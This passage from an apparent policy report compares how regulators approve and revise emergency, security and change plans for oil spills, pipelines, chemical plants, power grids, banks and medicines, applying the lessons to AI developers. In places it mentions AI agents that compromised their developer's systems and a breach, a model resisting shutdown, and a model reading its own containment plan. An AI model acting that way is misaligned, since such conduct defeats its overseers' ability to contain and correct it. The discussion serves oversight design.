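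Approval also depends on the company keeping its commitments. A marine terminal must stop handling oil if its response contracts are no longer valid or it isn't following its plan, according to FindLaw's *Operating restrictions and interim operating authorization*. This penalty is more direct than a fine after an accident, because a terminal that stops paying for its response boats loses the right to handle oil.

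### Changing an approved plan

Most of the rules on changes deal with events that make a plan out of date. A company that builds a new tank, switches to a heavier oil or loses a contractor has to revise its plan and submit the revision. An offshore operator has 15 days to do this after a change that significantly reduces its ability to respond. By contrast, an American nuclear plant needs approval before it weakens its emergency plan.

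PHMSA's rule is closest to file-and-use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Response Plans for Onshore Oil Pipelines*, an operator must "immediately modify" its plan when new conditions or information, such as a change to emergency procedures or a new qualified individual, would substantially affect how it carries out the plan. It must send the change to PHMSA within 30 days. If PHMSA finds the change deficient, the operator can respond, ask for an informal meeting and petition for reconsideration. The operator normally has 30 days to comply with the final decision.

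Under this rule, OpenAI could have immediately adopted its 30-minute limit on investigating suspicious runs and filed it within a month. A developer could also have weakened its plan for those first weeks, but an official could have ordered it to reverse the change.

The Coast Guard uses something like deemed approval for some revisions at marine terminals. These revisions take effect within 30 days of submission unless the local Coast Guard commander objects in writing, according to FindLaw.

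Companies don't need EPA's approval for trivial updates such as new staff lists and telephone numbers, though they send EPA these updates as they occur. A new response contractor doesn't need approval either, if the change doesn't materially affect the help available. EPA's *Reviewing and updating a Facility Response Plan* applies the 60-day deadline only to changes that may materially affect the response to a worst-case spill.

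### Deepwater Horizon and BP's plan

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 workers. The rig was working on the Macondo well, which leaked oil for 87 days. BP had a regional response plan of nearly 600 pages that covered its operations across the Gulf, and the Minerals Management Service had approved it in 2009.

*Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the spill, described several embarrassing errors in BP's response plan. BP had listed walruses, sea lions and sea otters as local wildlife, though none live in the Gulf. It had copied part of the section on natural resources from government websites without checking whether the material applied to the Gulf. The plan also named a wildlife expert who had died years before, and the web address it gave for a response contractor led to a Japanese entertainment site.

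A careful reader could have found those mistakes in an afternoon, but the claims about equipment were more dangerous. BP had planned for a worst-case leak of 250,000 barrels a day from an exploratory well, and claimed that its contractors' vessels could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. The government later estimated that the well had leaked at most about 62,000 barrels a day. Although BP had planned for a much bigger spill, skimming vessels collected about 3% of the oil. That is an average of less than 2,000 barrels a day, based on the government's estimate of 4.9 million barrels in total.

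Part of the gap came from how the rules measure capacity. Operators count 20% of the amount that a skimmer's manufacturer says it can process in 24 hours, so a machine rated at 10,000 barrels a day counts as 2,000. The reduction allows for darkness, waves and the condition of the oil, but it doesn't account for how quickly crews can find oil thick enough to collect. An official could check BP's arithmetic and approve a figure that had little to do with how much oil the skimmers would collect in an actual spill.

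BP was also poorly prepared to stop the leak at its source, about 5,000 feet below the surface. Its engineers had to develop and test ways of containing the oil while the well was still leaking.

ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell had made the same mistakes in plans almost identical to BP's, and three of those plans also mentioned walruses. If one company finds wording that a regulator will approve, its competitors have good reason to copy it. A reviewer who mainly checks that each required section is present will then approve the same weakness across the industry.

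The commission recommended that the Coast Guard, EPA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration also review and approve offshore response plans, and that the public be able to comment before approval. This would add reviewers who knew about wildlife and oil cleanup. It would also slow each approval, and each agency might assume that another had checked the difficult part.

### The Marshall pipeline spill

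Enbridge's Line 6B burst near Marshall on 25 July 2010, ten days after BP capped its well. Control room staff misread the alarms and restarted the pipeline twice, pumping more oil through the break. They learned of the rupture more than 17 hours after it happened, when a gas company worker who had seen the oil told them. About 840,000 gallons escaped, and much of it reached the Kalamazoo River.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) that Enbridge had failed to ensure that enough well-trained and well-equipped responders would be available, and that this made the environmental damage worse. It also blamed PHMSA for giving operators too little guidance on response planning and for approving a deficient plan.

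PHMSA had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time employees to review about 450 plans. Reviewing each plan every five years would have given them about four working days per plan, with no time left for updates or exercises. Four days is enough to read a plan closely, but probably not to visit the sites and check whether contractors could reach them in time. PHMSA could legally reject a plan, but it had too few staff to catch most of the bad ones (a low *q*, in the rough test used earlier).

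The rule also gave those reviewers little to measure a plan against. It divides response equipment into three tiers, which must be available within 12, 36 and 60 hours in most places, and within 6, 30 and 54 hours at major river crossings. But it doesn't set a minimum amount of equipment for each tier. EPA's rule requires companies to use a set method to calculate what they need, or to explain why that method isn't appropriate.

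Another weakness is in the calculation of the worst case. A pipeline operator estimates how long the leak would last and how long a shutdown would take, then multiplies the total by the maximum flow and adds the oil that would drain out afterwards. If it has no historical data, it may use its own best estimate of the times. Suppose a pipeline carries 10,000 barrels an hour. An operator that expects to stop the flow in 15 minutes would plan for 2,500 barrels plus drainage, while one that allows 17 hours would plan for 170,000. (The Marshall spill was only about 20,000 barrels, because the pipeline was shut down for much of that time.)

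The size of the planned response therefore depends on how quickly the company expects to notice the accident. The same would be true of an AI developer's plan. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July 2026 intrusion by its own agents, so a plan that assumed detection within an hour would have underestimated how much the agents could do before they were detected.

### What changed after 2010

In 2011, the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service and gave its safety work to the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). The department also began asking deepwater operators to show that they could contain a leak at the seabed, and oil companies set up shared equipment for this. Several official investigations led to wider reforms, including a well control rule that BSEE proposed in 2015, according to vLex's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental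 Shelf*.

BSEE now treats plan review as only one part of its work on spills. Its *Oil Spill Preparedness Division Manual* (2017) has separate parts on plan review, exercises, equipment verification and enforcement. This is sensible because a reviewer can't tell from a plan whether a pump works. But an improvement in BSEE's procedure doesn't prove that operators' plans have improved.

Some of the old assumptions were still in the rules in August 2026. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Related Requirements for Outer Continental Shelf Facilities* set a skimmer's estimated recovery capacity at 20% of its rated capacity, unless the operator had evidence for another figure. Drilling companies still had to plan for a blowout lasting 30 days, about a third as long as Macondo's.

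For pipelines, the NTSB recommended auditing PHMSA's programme for reviewing response plans and giving the programme enough resources to work properly. A 2011 federal law lets anyone make a written request for a copy of a pipeline response plan, though PHMSA can withhold details such as security-sensitive information. This allows outsiders to look for errors that an overworked official might miss. But PHMSA still doesn't specify in its rule how much equipment each tier needs.

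### Clarke's "fantasy documents"

More than a decade earlier, the sociologist Lee Clarke had explained in *Mission Improbable* (1999) how a plan like BP's could come about. He studied plans for huge oil spills, nuclear accidents and nuclear war. Organisations have little experience of such disasters and can't really know whether their plans would work. But they need to persuade regulators, the public and often themselves that they are in control, so they write detailed plans.

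Clarke calls these plans "fantasy documents", though the people who write them needn't be lying. Planners often treat a disaster as a larger version of something they know how to handle. A company that has cleaned up small spills in calm water might assume that it could clean up an enormous one with more boats. Civil defence planners similarly compared evacuating cities before a nuclear war with evacuating them before a hurricane. Such comparisons make a plan look realistic but leave out what makes the disaster different.

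If Clarke is right, official approval can make a bad plan more harmful. People who distrust an oil company may accept its plan once a regulator has approved it, and the company may then put less effort into preventing accidents. BP's figure of nearly 500,000 barrels a day, for example, reassured people but did not help them predict what would happen.

Officials can check some of the promises in a response plan. For example, they can call a contractor at night, count its boats and ask to see its training records. Offshore operators must inspect their response equipment every month and exercise the whole plan at least once every three years. Each year they must also run a tabletop exercise without telling the team the scenario beforehand, and deploy some of the equipment. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement also holds unannounced drills, can require performance tests of equipment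 if its claimed capacity looks doubtful, and can order changes to a plan after a poor drill. Exercises at nuclear plants serve the same purpose.

These checks would have caught the dead expert and the wrong web address, and perhaps Enbridge's shortage of responders, but they work only if officials do them often enough. According to the Federal Register, PHMSA's pipeline office led just over 100 exercises between 1993 and February 2005, by which time 367 pipeline facilities had submitted plans. At that rate, the average facility would have a federally led exercise about once every 40 years.

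Drills are also a weaker answer to Clarke when the disaster has no close precedent. A crew can show that it can launch a skimmer, but no exercise releases 60,000 barrels of oil a day to test how much the skimmer would collect. An AI developer could likewise rehearse finding the person authorized to shut a model down, and an official could time the rehearsal. They would learn much less about whether the shutdown would work on a model that was trying to avoid it.

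### Britain's offshore safety case

Britain regulates offshore platforms through the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that an installation is safe enough to operate. The operator identifies what could cause a major accident, assesses the risks and explains why its precautions are adequate. It must also show that it has reduced those risks as far as is reasonably practicable, meaning to the point where the burden of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

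The safety case requirement resulted from the July 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator be required to submit a safety case. The current rules, the *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, put into British law an EU directive that followed Deepwater Horizon.

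An operator can't run an installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. American operators also need approval for their spill plans, but a safety case covers much more, because it deals with preventing accidents as well as responding to them. A reviewer can therefore check whether the emergency arrangements suit the hazards of that particular platform. That check is easy to skip when a plan covers a whole region, as BP's did. In AI, the EU's Model Report comes closest to a safety case, because the developer has to explain in it why a model's risks are acceptable. But the developer can launch the model without the AI Office accepting the report.

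The operator must also get a revised safety case accepted before making a material change. It normally submits the revision at least three months before the change, though the regulator can agree to a shorter period. Other changes don't need acceptance, but the operator must thoroughly review the whole case at least every five years. The regulator charges operators for the time it spends on assessment, so it is less likely to have only one and a half people for 450 plans.

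A safety case can still become a fantasy document. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe, and they missed the hazard that destroyed the plane. A structured argument can help reviewers find weak steps only if they look for them.

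Under the British rules, an operator must normally follow the procedures in its safety case, but it has a defence if following them would have been worse for people's safety and there was no time to revise the case. This defence covers a single decision in a crisis and doesn't permanently change the procedure. Under a system like this, OpenAI could have paused a dangerous run immediately. But if its 30-minute rule, announced on 18 August, had counted as a material change, the company would have had to wait until mid-November to adopt it, unless the regulator had agreed to a shorter period.

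## Chemical plants, pipelines and power grids: security and cyber plans

Oil spill plans deal with accidents, but chemical plants, pipelines and power companies also have to plan for attacks. An attacker with a copy of a plan can work around it, so regulators have a reason to leave such plans with the companies. Of the four American regimes below, only the one for chemical plants required the regulator to approve how a company planned to respond to an attack, and that regime lapsed in 2023.

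| Regime | Does a regulator receive the response plan? | Does a regulator approve it? | How often must the company test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants, until July 2023 | Yes, within a wider security plan | Yes, after an inspection | As its approved plan provides |
| Critical pipelines | On request | No, but it approves two related plans | Every year |
| Power grid | Auditors can see it | No | Every 15 months |
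| New York financial firms | On request | No, but executives certify compliance | Every year |

### Chemical plants and the approval backlog

In 2006 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set security standards for sites that terrorists might attack or steal chemicals from. DHS started the resulting programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), the next year.

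The Congressional Research Service's *Implementation of Chemical Facility* (2014) describes how DHS approved site security plans. A company registered its site if it held more than a set amount of a listed chemical, and DHS identified the high-risk sites. For each of these, the company submitted a vulnerability assessment and then a security plan. DHS reviewed the plan on paper and approved it only after inspectors had compared it with the site. CFATS inspectors could therefore check for physical measures such as fences, whereas the officials who approved BP's spill plan had relied on the company's claims about its equipment.

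A plan had to meet 18 performance standards, on subjects from fences to cybersecurity. One covered emergency response, including exercises with local police and firefighters. Companies could choose their own measures if DHS thought the result was good enough. This suited companies but made plans harder to review, because reviewers had to judge whether, say, cameras and a fence were as good as a guard. DHS hadn't given them guidance on this, so they treated the standards as a checklist, which Congress hadn't intended.

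In an internal memo that leaked in late 2011, the programme's director wrote that DHS had not approved a single plan, more than four years after the rules came out. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), attributes the delay to an interim system in which specialists read each plan one after another, and thousands of plans then had to pass through one quality reviewer. In July 2012, DHS began having teams read different parts of a plan at the same time and return a faulty plan as soon as they found the fault. It approved 18 plans in the next six months.

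About 3,120 plans were still waiting in January 2013. DHS expected to approve 30 to 40 a month, so GAO calculated that the queue would take seven to nine years to clear. That estimate left out about 900 sites that DHS hadn't finished ranking by risk. DHS checked whether companies were following their plans only after approving them, so the backlog delayed inspections too.

DHS had trouble hiring people with the right skills, and its review procedure wasted the time of the staff it had. Lack of money was not the main problem, since DHS had spent about $442 million on the programme by 2012 and had 242 authorised positions that year, compared with the 1.5 reviewers who handled pipeline spill plans.

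DHS sped up mainly by accepting imperfect plans. It sent inspectors to a site while some questions about the plan were still open, and it planned to finish the most dangerous sites first. It also approved plans before deciding how companies should check staff for terrorist links, which was part of the background-check standard. If DHS had insisted on approving every part of a plan together, its indecision on that standard would have delayed approval for every site.

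By mid-2015, DHS had completed 83 compliance inspections, and GAO calculated that the backlog would be gone the next year, according to the specialist blog Chemical Facility Security News (2015). The earlier estimate was much longer. According to HSToday's report on a later GAO review, DHS still wasn't measuring in 2018 how much its inspections reduced sites' vulnerability. We therefore can't say how much safer DHS's approval of plans made anyone.

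In 2014 Congress also created an expedited route for sites in the two lower-risk tiers. A company could adopt measures that DHS had specified in advance and certify that it had done so, and DHS would check only for obvious deficiencies. Chemical Facility Security News expected this to speed up approvals, but by April 2017 only two of about 2,500 eligible sites had used it. Most sites had already submitted ordinary plans, and companies may also have found the fixed measures too rigid. If a regulator offered AI developers quick approval for a standard incident-response plan, few might use it either, since the leading developers have already written their own.

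An AI regulator would have far fewer plans to read. If a dozen developers each revised their frameworks five times a year, as Anthropic did in 2026, the agency would receive 60 revisions a year. Reviewing them at the pace DHS expected in 2013 would take about two months, although an AI safety framework is probably harder to assess than physical security measures such as fences.

The chemical programme's legal authority expired on 28 July 2023 because Congress didn't renew it. The House had voted 409 to 1 for an extension that month, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. DHS then lost the power to require plans, inspect sites or fine companies for ignoring plans it had approved. Congress does not appear to have restored these powers.

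### Pipelines: which plans need approval

In May 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to a week-long shutdown of 5,500 miles of fuel pipeline serving the US East Coast, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which regulates pipeline security, responded with emergency directives. The first, issued that month, required critical pipeline companies to report cyber incidents, appoint a coordinator whom officials could reach at any hour, and look for gaps in their own security, according to a later Federal Register notice.

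A second directive followed in July. It required "specific mitigation measures" against ransomware and other known threats, as well as a contingency and recovery plan (TSA, *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements critical pipeline*, 2021). A year later TSA replaced most of the specific measures with outcomes that companies had to achieve, which it called "performance-based" measures (TSA, 2022). TSA made this change to let companies choose measures that suited their own systems (Federal Register, *Ratification of Security Directives*, 2023). For example, a company now writes its own schedule for resetting passwords and explains how it will protect any control systems that can't follow it.

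This flexibility is also why TSA has to approve plans. When TSA prescribed the measures, an inspector could check a company against the directive. Once each company chose its own measures, the inspector needed a record of what the company had chosen and TSA had accepted. TSA (2026) explains in a filing to the White House budget office that the approved plan gives both sides an agreed standard for inspections. California also enforces frameworks that developers write themselves, but no official approves the text first, which left room for the dispute over OpenAI's wording.

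TSA doesn't approve everything, though. TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02E* (2024) requires three plans and treats them differently.

| Plan | What it covers | What TSA does |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation plan | Separating networks, controlling access, monitoring and updating software | Approves it and inspects against it |
| Incident-response plan | Containing an intrusion, isolating systems and protecting backups | Can ask to see it, but doesn't approve it |
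| Assessment plan | How the company will test its security measures, at least a third of them each year | Approves a new version every year |

TSA doesn't approve the incident-response plan, but the directive is much more specific about what the plan must contain than any American AI law. The plan must provide for prompt containment, keep malicious code from spreading, protect backups, and set out how the company would isolate its control systems from its office network. It must also state, by job title, who is responsible for each measure. Every year the company must rehearse at least two of those four objectives, and the people responsible must take part. The directive doesn't require the company to change objectives from year to year, so it could keep rehearsing the two it does best.

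TSA doesn't explain why the response plan needs no approval. It reports that most pipeline companies already had one, and estimates that keeping it current takes about 80 hours a year, compared with 400 for the implementation plan. Perhaps TSA saw more to gain from reviewing defences that companies didn't yet have. It is still odd that a pipeline company may need a federal agency's approval for its plan to clean up an oil spill, but needs no approval for its plan to respond to a cyberattack that caused the spill.

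The Coast Guard, which like TSA is part of DHS, chose instead to require approval. American-flagged ships, ports and offshore facilities must submit a cybersecurity plan for its approval by July 2027, and the plan must include incident response and identify who can make decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Coast Guard has considered giving ships another two to five years. It will take some time to learn whether Coast Guard approval produces better plans than TSA's requests to see them.

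### Changing an approved pipeline plan

A pipeline company has to ask TSA to amend its implementation plan if it makes a permanent change to its approved measures, which TSA defines as one intended to last at least 45 days. The request isn't due until 50 days after the change takes effect. TSA can approve the amendment if it serves the public interest and still provides the required level of security. If TSA refuses, the company has 30 days to ask it to reconsider.

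This is close to file-and-use. The company must "implement and maintain all measures" in the plan that TSA approved, yet it can apparently change one of them and wait seven weeks before reporting it. The directive doesn't settle whether the old measure still binds the company in the meantime, and it sets no deadline for TSA's answer. A cautious company would probably ask before loosening a measure, since TSA might refuse and then penalise it for the weeks it spent under the weaker one. A company that was tightening its security could make the change before asking with little risk.

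The 45-day threshold suits emergencies. OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face breach would not have needed an amendment. The 30-minute rule for suspicious runs was a lasting change, so if OpenAI had put it in an approved implementation plan, OpenAI could have started using the rule on 18 August and filed the amendment request by 7 October. In a TSA-style response plan, the rule would have needed no filing. But a company could also suspend a safeguard for 44 days without asking for an amendment, and the directive doesn't add repeated suspensions together.

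Approval has sometimes been slow. Between 2021 and 2023, companies often had to revise and resubmit their first plans several times because they were confused about what TSA wanted and in how much detail. TSA worked through these problems with companies individually, and by January 2026 every covered company had an approved implementation plan and assessment plan. That would have been much harder at the scale of CFATS, since TSA was dealing with only about 100 companies, which carry 85% of the hazardous liquids and natural gas that American pipelines transport.

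All of this still rests on emergency directives that TSA has to keep renewing. The 2024 directive was due to expire after a year, and another replaced it in May 2025, according to the security company Dragos's summary, *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025). TSA's *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024) proposed a permanent rule for 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators. Most would need an approved programme for managing cyber risk, though bus companies would mainly have to report incidents. TSA had not finalised the rule by June 2026, five years after the Colonial attack, and the Congressional Research Service notes that President Trump's orders to reduce regulation could delay it further.

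### Power grids: fixed deadlines and audits

American power companies follow cybersecurity standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes rules for the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve each standard before it becomes binding. FERC (2019) addressed NERC's request for approval of CIP-008-6, an incident-response standard that took effect in 2021. NERC has since written a successor, *CIP-008-7*.

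FERC therefore judges the general requirements once, and no official has to approve each company's plan. Under CIP-008-6, a company that runs important grid systems must have a plan that covers how it identifies, classifies and handles incidents, and who does what. It then has to meet a series of deadlines:

- test the plan at least every 15 months;
- record any lessons and update the plan within 90 days of finishing a test or the response to a reportable incident;
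- update the plan within 60 days of a change in staff roles or technology that would affect the company's ability to carry it out;
- report a successful attack within an hour of identifying it as reportable, and an attempted one by the end of the next day.

A tabletop discussion or a real reportable incident counts as a test of the plan. The company must also record where its staff departed from the plan. This is one of the better requirements in the standard, because people who ignore a plan in an emergency often have a good reason, and the company can use the record to find the parts that need rewriting. California's S.B. 53 sets no deadline for updating a framework after an incident.

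Companies don't file the plan. Regional bodies under NERC audit the companies, which have to produce the plan and dated evidence that they met each deadline. An auditor can easily check whether a company updated its plan on time, but will find it much harder to judge whether the update was any good. The standard also gives the auditor little basis for objecting to a poor plan that has all the required parts. A company can weaken its plan without approval, as long as those parts remain.

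The deadlines would have suited OpenAI's case fairly well. OpenAI announced its new rules on pausing 29 days after it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, well within 90 days. But under a rule like the grid's, it would also have had to add the changes to its written plan within 90 days of finishing its response, which would have limited how long staff could work under rules missing from the official document.

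### New York's yearly certificate

New York's Department of Financial Services has regulated the cybersecurity of banks, insurers and other financial firms since 2017 under a rule called 23 NYCRR 500. The department now also houses DIGIT, which oversees AI developers under the RAISE Act, so its approach to financial firms is a plausible guide to what it might later ask of AI companies.

A financial firm covered by the full rule must write and keep an incident-response plan that defines who has authority to make which decisions. It must test the plan at least once a year with the staff and managers who would be critical in an emergency. The firm doesn't have to send the plan to the department, but it must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and examiners can ask to see its documents.

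By 15 April each year, the firm must certify that it materially complied with the rule during the previous year. Its most senior executive and its head of information security both sign. If the firm didn't comply, it must instead say so, identify the sections it failed to meet, and give a timetable for fixing the problems. The department added this option in 2023. Officials learn more from it than from a certificate, because they can see where a firm is weak without reading every plan.

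The reliability of a certificate depends on the people who sign it. In 2021 a mortgage lender, Residential Mortgage Services, agreed to pay $1.5 million after examiners discovered an email breach that it hadn't reported. The lender had certified its compliance for that year. The false certificate made the case easier to bring, but the examination uncovered the breach. DIGIT is so new that it would struggle to find false certificates if it relied on AI developers to certify their compliance now.

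The certificate also certifies only compliance, so a chief executive can honestly sign it for a plan that wouldn't work. Its main effect is probably inside the company, because an executive who personally attests to a rehearsal has a reason to ask whether it took place, and perhaps how it went.

### Keeping filed plans secret

A detailed response plan is useful to an attacker because it could reveal which alarms the company watches, how long staff wait before they shut something down, and whose account an intruder should disable first. If a regulator collects these plans, an attacker could also steal them all from one place.

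In January 2024, hackers broke into the online system where chemical companies had filed their CFATS documents. That June, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that had run the programme, told companies that the intruders might have seen vulnerability assessments and site security plans. CISA found no evidence that they had taken any data, and the files were encrypted. The programme's legal authority had lapsed six months before the break-in, so the government could no longer enforce the plans, but companies still faced the risk of a leak.

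Federal law created a special category of protected information for CFATS, exempted the security plans from public records requests, and required courts in enforcement cases to treat them much like classified material. People needed training and a reason to know before they could read a plan. These rules did not protect against an intruder who was already inside the system.

TSA publishes its pipeline directives but treats everything companies submit under them as sensitive security information, which only people with a need to know may see. DHS can share a plan with other agencies, and can use the information in its own reports after removing details about the company. TSA says it gives companies no assurance of confidentiality, but that DHS will try to protect trade secrets and commercial information as far as the law allows.

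Grid regulators and New York's financial regulator reduce the risk by collecting less. A New York certificate contains nothing that would help a hacker, although an admission of non-compliance might, and state law exempts information that firms provide under the rule from some public disclosure. Grid companies show their plans to auditors, and federal law protects sensitive details about energy infrastructure from public records requests. Since 2020, FERC and NERC have also withheld the names of companies that break the cybersecurity standards, because they worried that attackers would use the names to choose targets. As a result, customers can't find out whether their own power company has broken the standards.

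Secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding errors in response plans. BP's spill plan for the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses, which don't live there, and anyone could notice the mistake once the plan was public. If a pipeline's cyber plan names an employee who has left, only the company and perhaps a TSA inspector can spot it. AI developers publish their frameworks, so outsiders such as the Midas Project can compare them with what the companies do. This outside check is worth keeping for general commitments, such as when a developer will pause, but it doesn't justify publishing the alarm settings.

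An AI developer's intruder may be its own model. OpenAI's agents compromised some of the company's internal systems before they reached Hugging Face, so they might have been able to read a containment plan stored there. A published plan could also end up in the training data for a company's next model. Developers therefore have a stronger reason than pipeline companies to keep some details off their ordinary networks, and a regulator that held copies would need to be at least as careful.

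An official could instead read the full plan at the developer's office and take no copy away, as Illinois developers can require of their auditors. The agency would then have no plan to consult during an incident, but the developer could send it a digital fingerprint of each version, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone edited the text. After an incident, officials could ask for the plan and confirm that it was the version in force at the time, without having stored a document worth stealing.

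## Medicines and banks: review that comes after the change

This section covers drug labels, manufacturing processes and medical software updates, which aren't incident-response plans, because American regulators sometimes let a company use a new version before they have finished reviewing it. It also covers the plans that large banks file for their own failure, since the banks keep operating while regulators review them. Medicines regulators sort changes by how much harm they could do, whereas bank regulators take the whole plan and can reject it later.

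### Four speeds for changing a medicine

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a new drug together with its ingredients, manufacturing process and label. A company that later wants to change any of these follows federal regulation 21 CFR 314.70, *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* (new drug application). For all but the smallest changes, the company sends FDA a "supplement" describing the change and the evidence for it.

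| Potential for harm | When the company may distribute the changed drug | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | After FDA approves the supplement | A new sterilisation method; most changes to the drug's formula |
| Moderate | 30 days after FDA receives the supplement, unless FDA objects | A new container closure that doesn't affect quality |
| Moderate, in a category FDA has designated | As soon as FDA receives the supplement | An extra quality control; a stronger warning |
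| Minimal | At once, with a description in the next annual report | Removing a colouring; an editorial change to the label |

During the 30 days, FDA can tell the company that the change needs approval or that information is missing. In either case, the company can't distribute the changed drug yet. If FDA doesn't reply, the company can start selling it, but the review continues, so FDA's silence doesn't count as approval. If FDA later disapproves a manufacturing change, it can order the company to stop distributing drugs made that way.

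FDA's rules consider whether a change tightens or loosens controls, as well as how large it is. A company that adds a control to give more assurance of a drug's purity can use it as soon as FDA receives the supplement. Relaxing a limit in the approved specifications generally requires approval first, though the company may have to wait only 30 days if it is relaxing the limit to match an official standard. The nuclear rule on emergency plans makes a similar distinction, but FDA's regulation classifies many common changes in advance, so a company doesn't have to analyse each one from scratch.

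The company still first decides how significant a manufacturing change is. Even if it considers the change minor, it must assess the effects before distributing a drug made with the change. Every supplement and annual report must also list all the changes it contains. Anthropic's change log didn't mention a broadened exception to its commitments, so it would not have met that standard.

FDA can correct a company that files a major change as a moderate one, because the agency has 30 days to notice. It has much less protection if the company treats a major change as minor, because it might first read about the change in an annual report, after patients have been taking the changed drug for months.

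A company that needs approval can ask for a faster review for public health reasons, or if delay would cause it extraordinary hardship. But the regulation doesn't set a deadline for FDA to answer the request.

### Stronger warnings and *Wyeth v. Levine*

A drug company may learn of a new danger long before FDA can review new wording for the label. The company can therefore strengthen a warning, or add an instruction that makes the drug safer to use, as soon as FDA receives the supplement describing the change. FDA calls this "changes being effected". The change must reflect newly acquired information, and a new warning requires enough evidence that the drug causes the harm.

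This freedom doesn't extend to the "Highlights", the short summary at the top of many prescription labels. All but trivial changes to it need prior approval, even if they make a warning stronger. A company could add a warning to the body of the label today but have to wait before adding it to the part a busy doctor is most likely to read. FDA can avoid the delay by specifically asking the company to make the change immediately.

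The power to strengthen a warning also affects who is responsible when the label is inadequate. Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. The clinic gave it by "IV push", a method meant to inject the drug directly into a vein, but it entered an artery. She developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her right hand and forearm. After settling with the clinic, she sued Wyeth. The label warned of gangrene from injection into an artery but didn't tell doctors to avoid IV push.

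Wyeth argued that it couldn't have followed both Vermont's law and FDA's rules, because FDA had approved the label. The U.S. Department of Justice supported Wyeth in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*. They had a reasonable concern. If companies add every conceivable warning to protect themselves from juries, doctors may stop noticing the important ones, and an agency that sees many drugs is probably better placed to decide which warnings a label needs.

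In *Wyeth v Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Levine by six votes to three. Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for approval, and there was no evidence that FDA would ultimately have rejected the change. The majority considered it a fundamental misunderstanding to think that FDA, rather than the manufacturer, bears primary responsibility for drug labels.

The Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing*. A generic manufacturer has to use the same label as the brand-name drug, so it couldn't have strengthened the warning on its own. Five of the nine justices concluded that patients therefore couldn't sue it under state law for failing to do so. Whether a patient had a claim could then depend on whether the pharmacist had supplied the brand-name drug or a generic, even though the substance and the label were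 the same.

These two cases bear on the worry that approval would give AI developers an excuse when a plan fails. Requiring prior approval for every change could do that, because a developer could say it knew about the fault but wasn't allowed to fix it. The excuse is much weaker if the developer can strengthen its plan at once. *Wyeth* suggests that a regulator can approve a document and still leave its author responsible for keeping it adequate.

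### Approving future changes to AI medical devices

The medicines regulation also lets a company submit a protocol before it makes a manufacturing change, setting out the studies it will run and the results they must produce. Once FDA has approved the protocol, it may let the company report that type of change through a quicker route.

Congress created a broader version of this for medical devices in December 2022. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one. This suits software that includes AI, because a manufacturer may want to retrain its model as it gathers more data.

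FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August, is the current guidance for AI-enabled devices. It recommends that manufacturers describe the planned changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their effects. The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), explains the process in detail. A manufacturer first checks whether the plan describes the proposed change, then follows the authorised test protocol, including its performance thresholds. If the device passes with the change, the manufacturer documents its analysis and releases the new version.

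If the change isn't in the plan, the manufacturer must apply the ordinary rules on modifications, which may require a new application. If the plan covers the change but the new version fails its test, or the manufacturer skips part of the protocol, the manufacturer will probably need a new application. Selling a device after departing from the plan is generally illegal, and FDA can seek to seize the product or get a court order against the company. The lawyers Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the August guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change still needs a new submission.

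FDA must approve the plan and any later changes to it, so a manufacturer can't loosen a test that a new version is about to fail. A plan also can't take effect just because FDA hasn't responded, since a manufacturer can establish one only through a type of application that FDA decides. For the riskiest devices, FDA must also refuse the plan if the manufacturer's quality controls don't meet FDA's rules. This condition is sensible because FDA relies on the manufacturer to test future versions properly.

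FDA also guards against a series of updates gradually lowering the standard that new devices have to meet. Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has a change control plan, FDA compares the new one with the version it cleared or approved before any changes under that plan.

### One device: Fibresolve

Fibresolve is software that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Fibresolve's maker, Imvaria, used a change control plan to produce a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses the first version.

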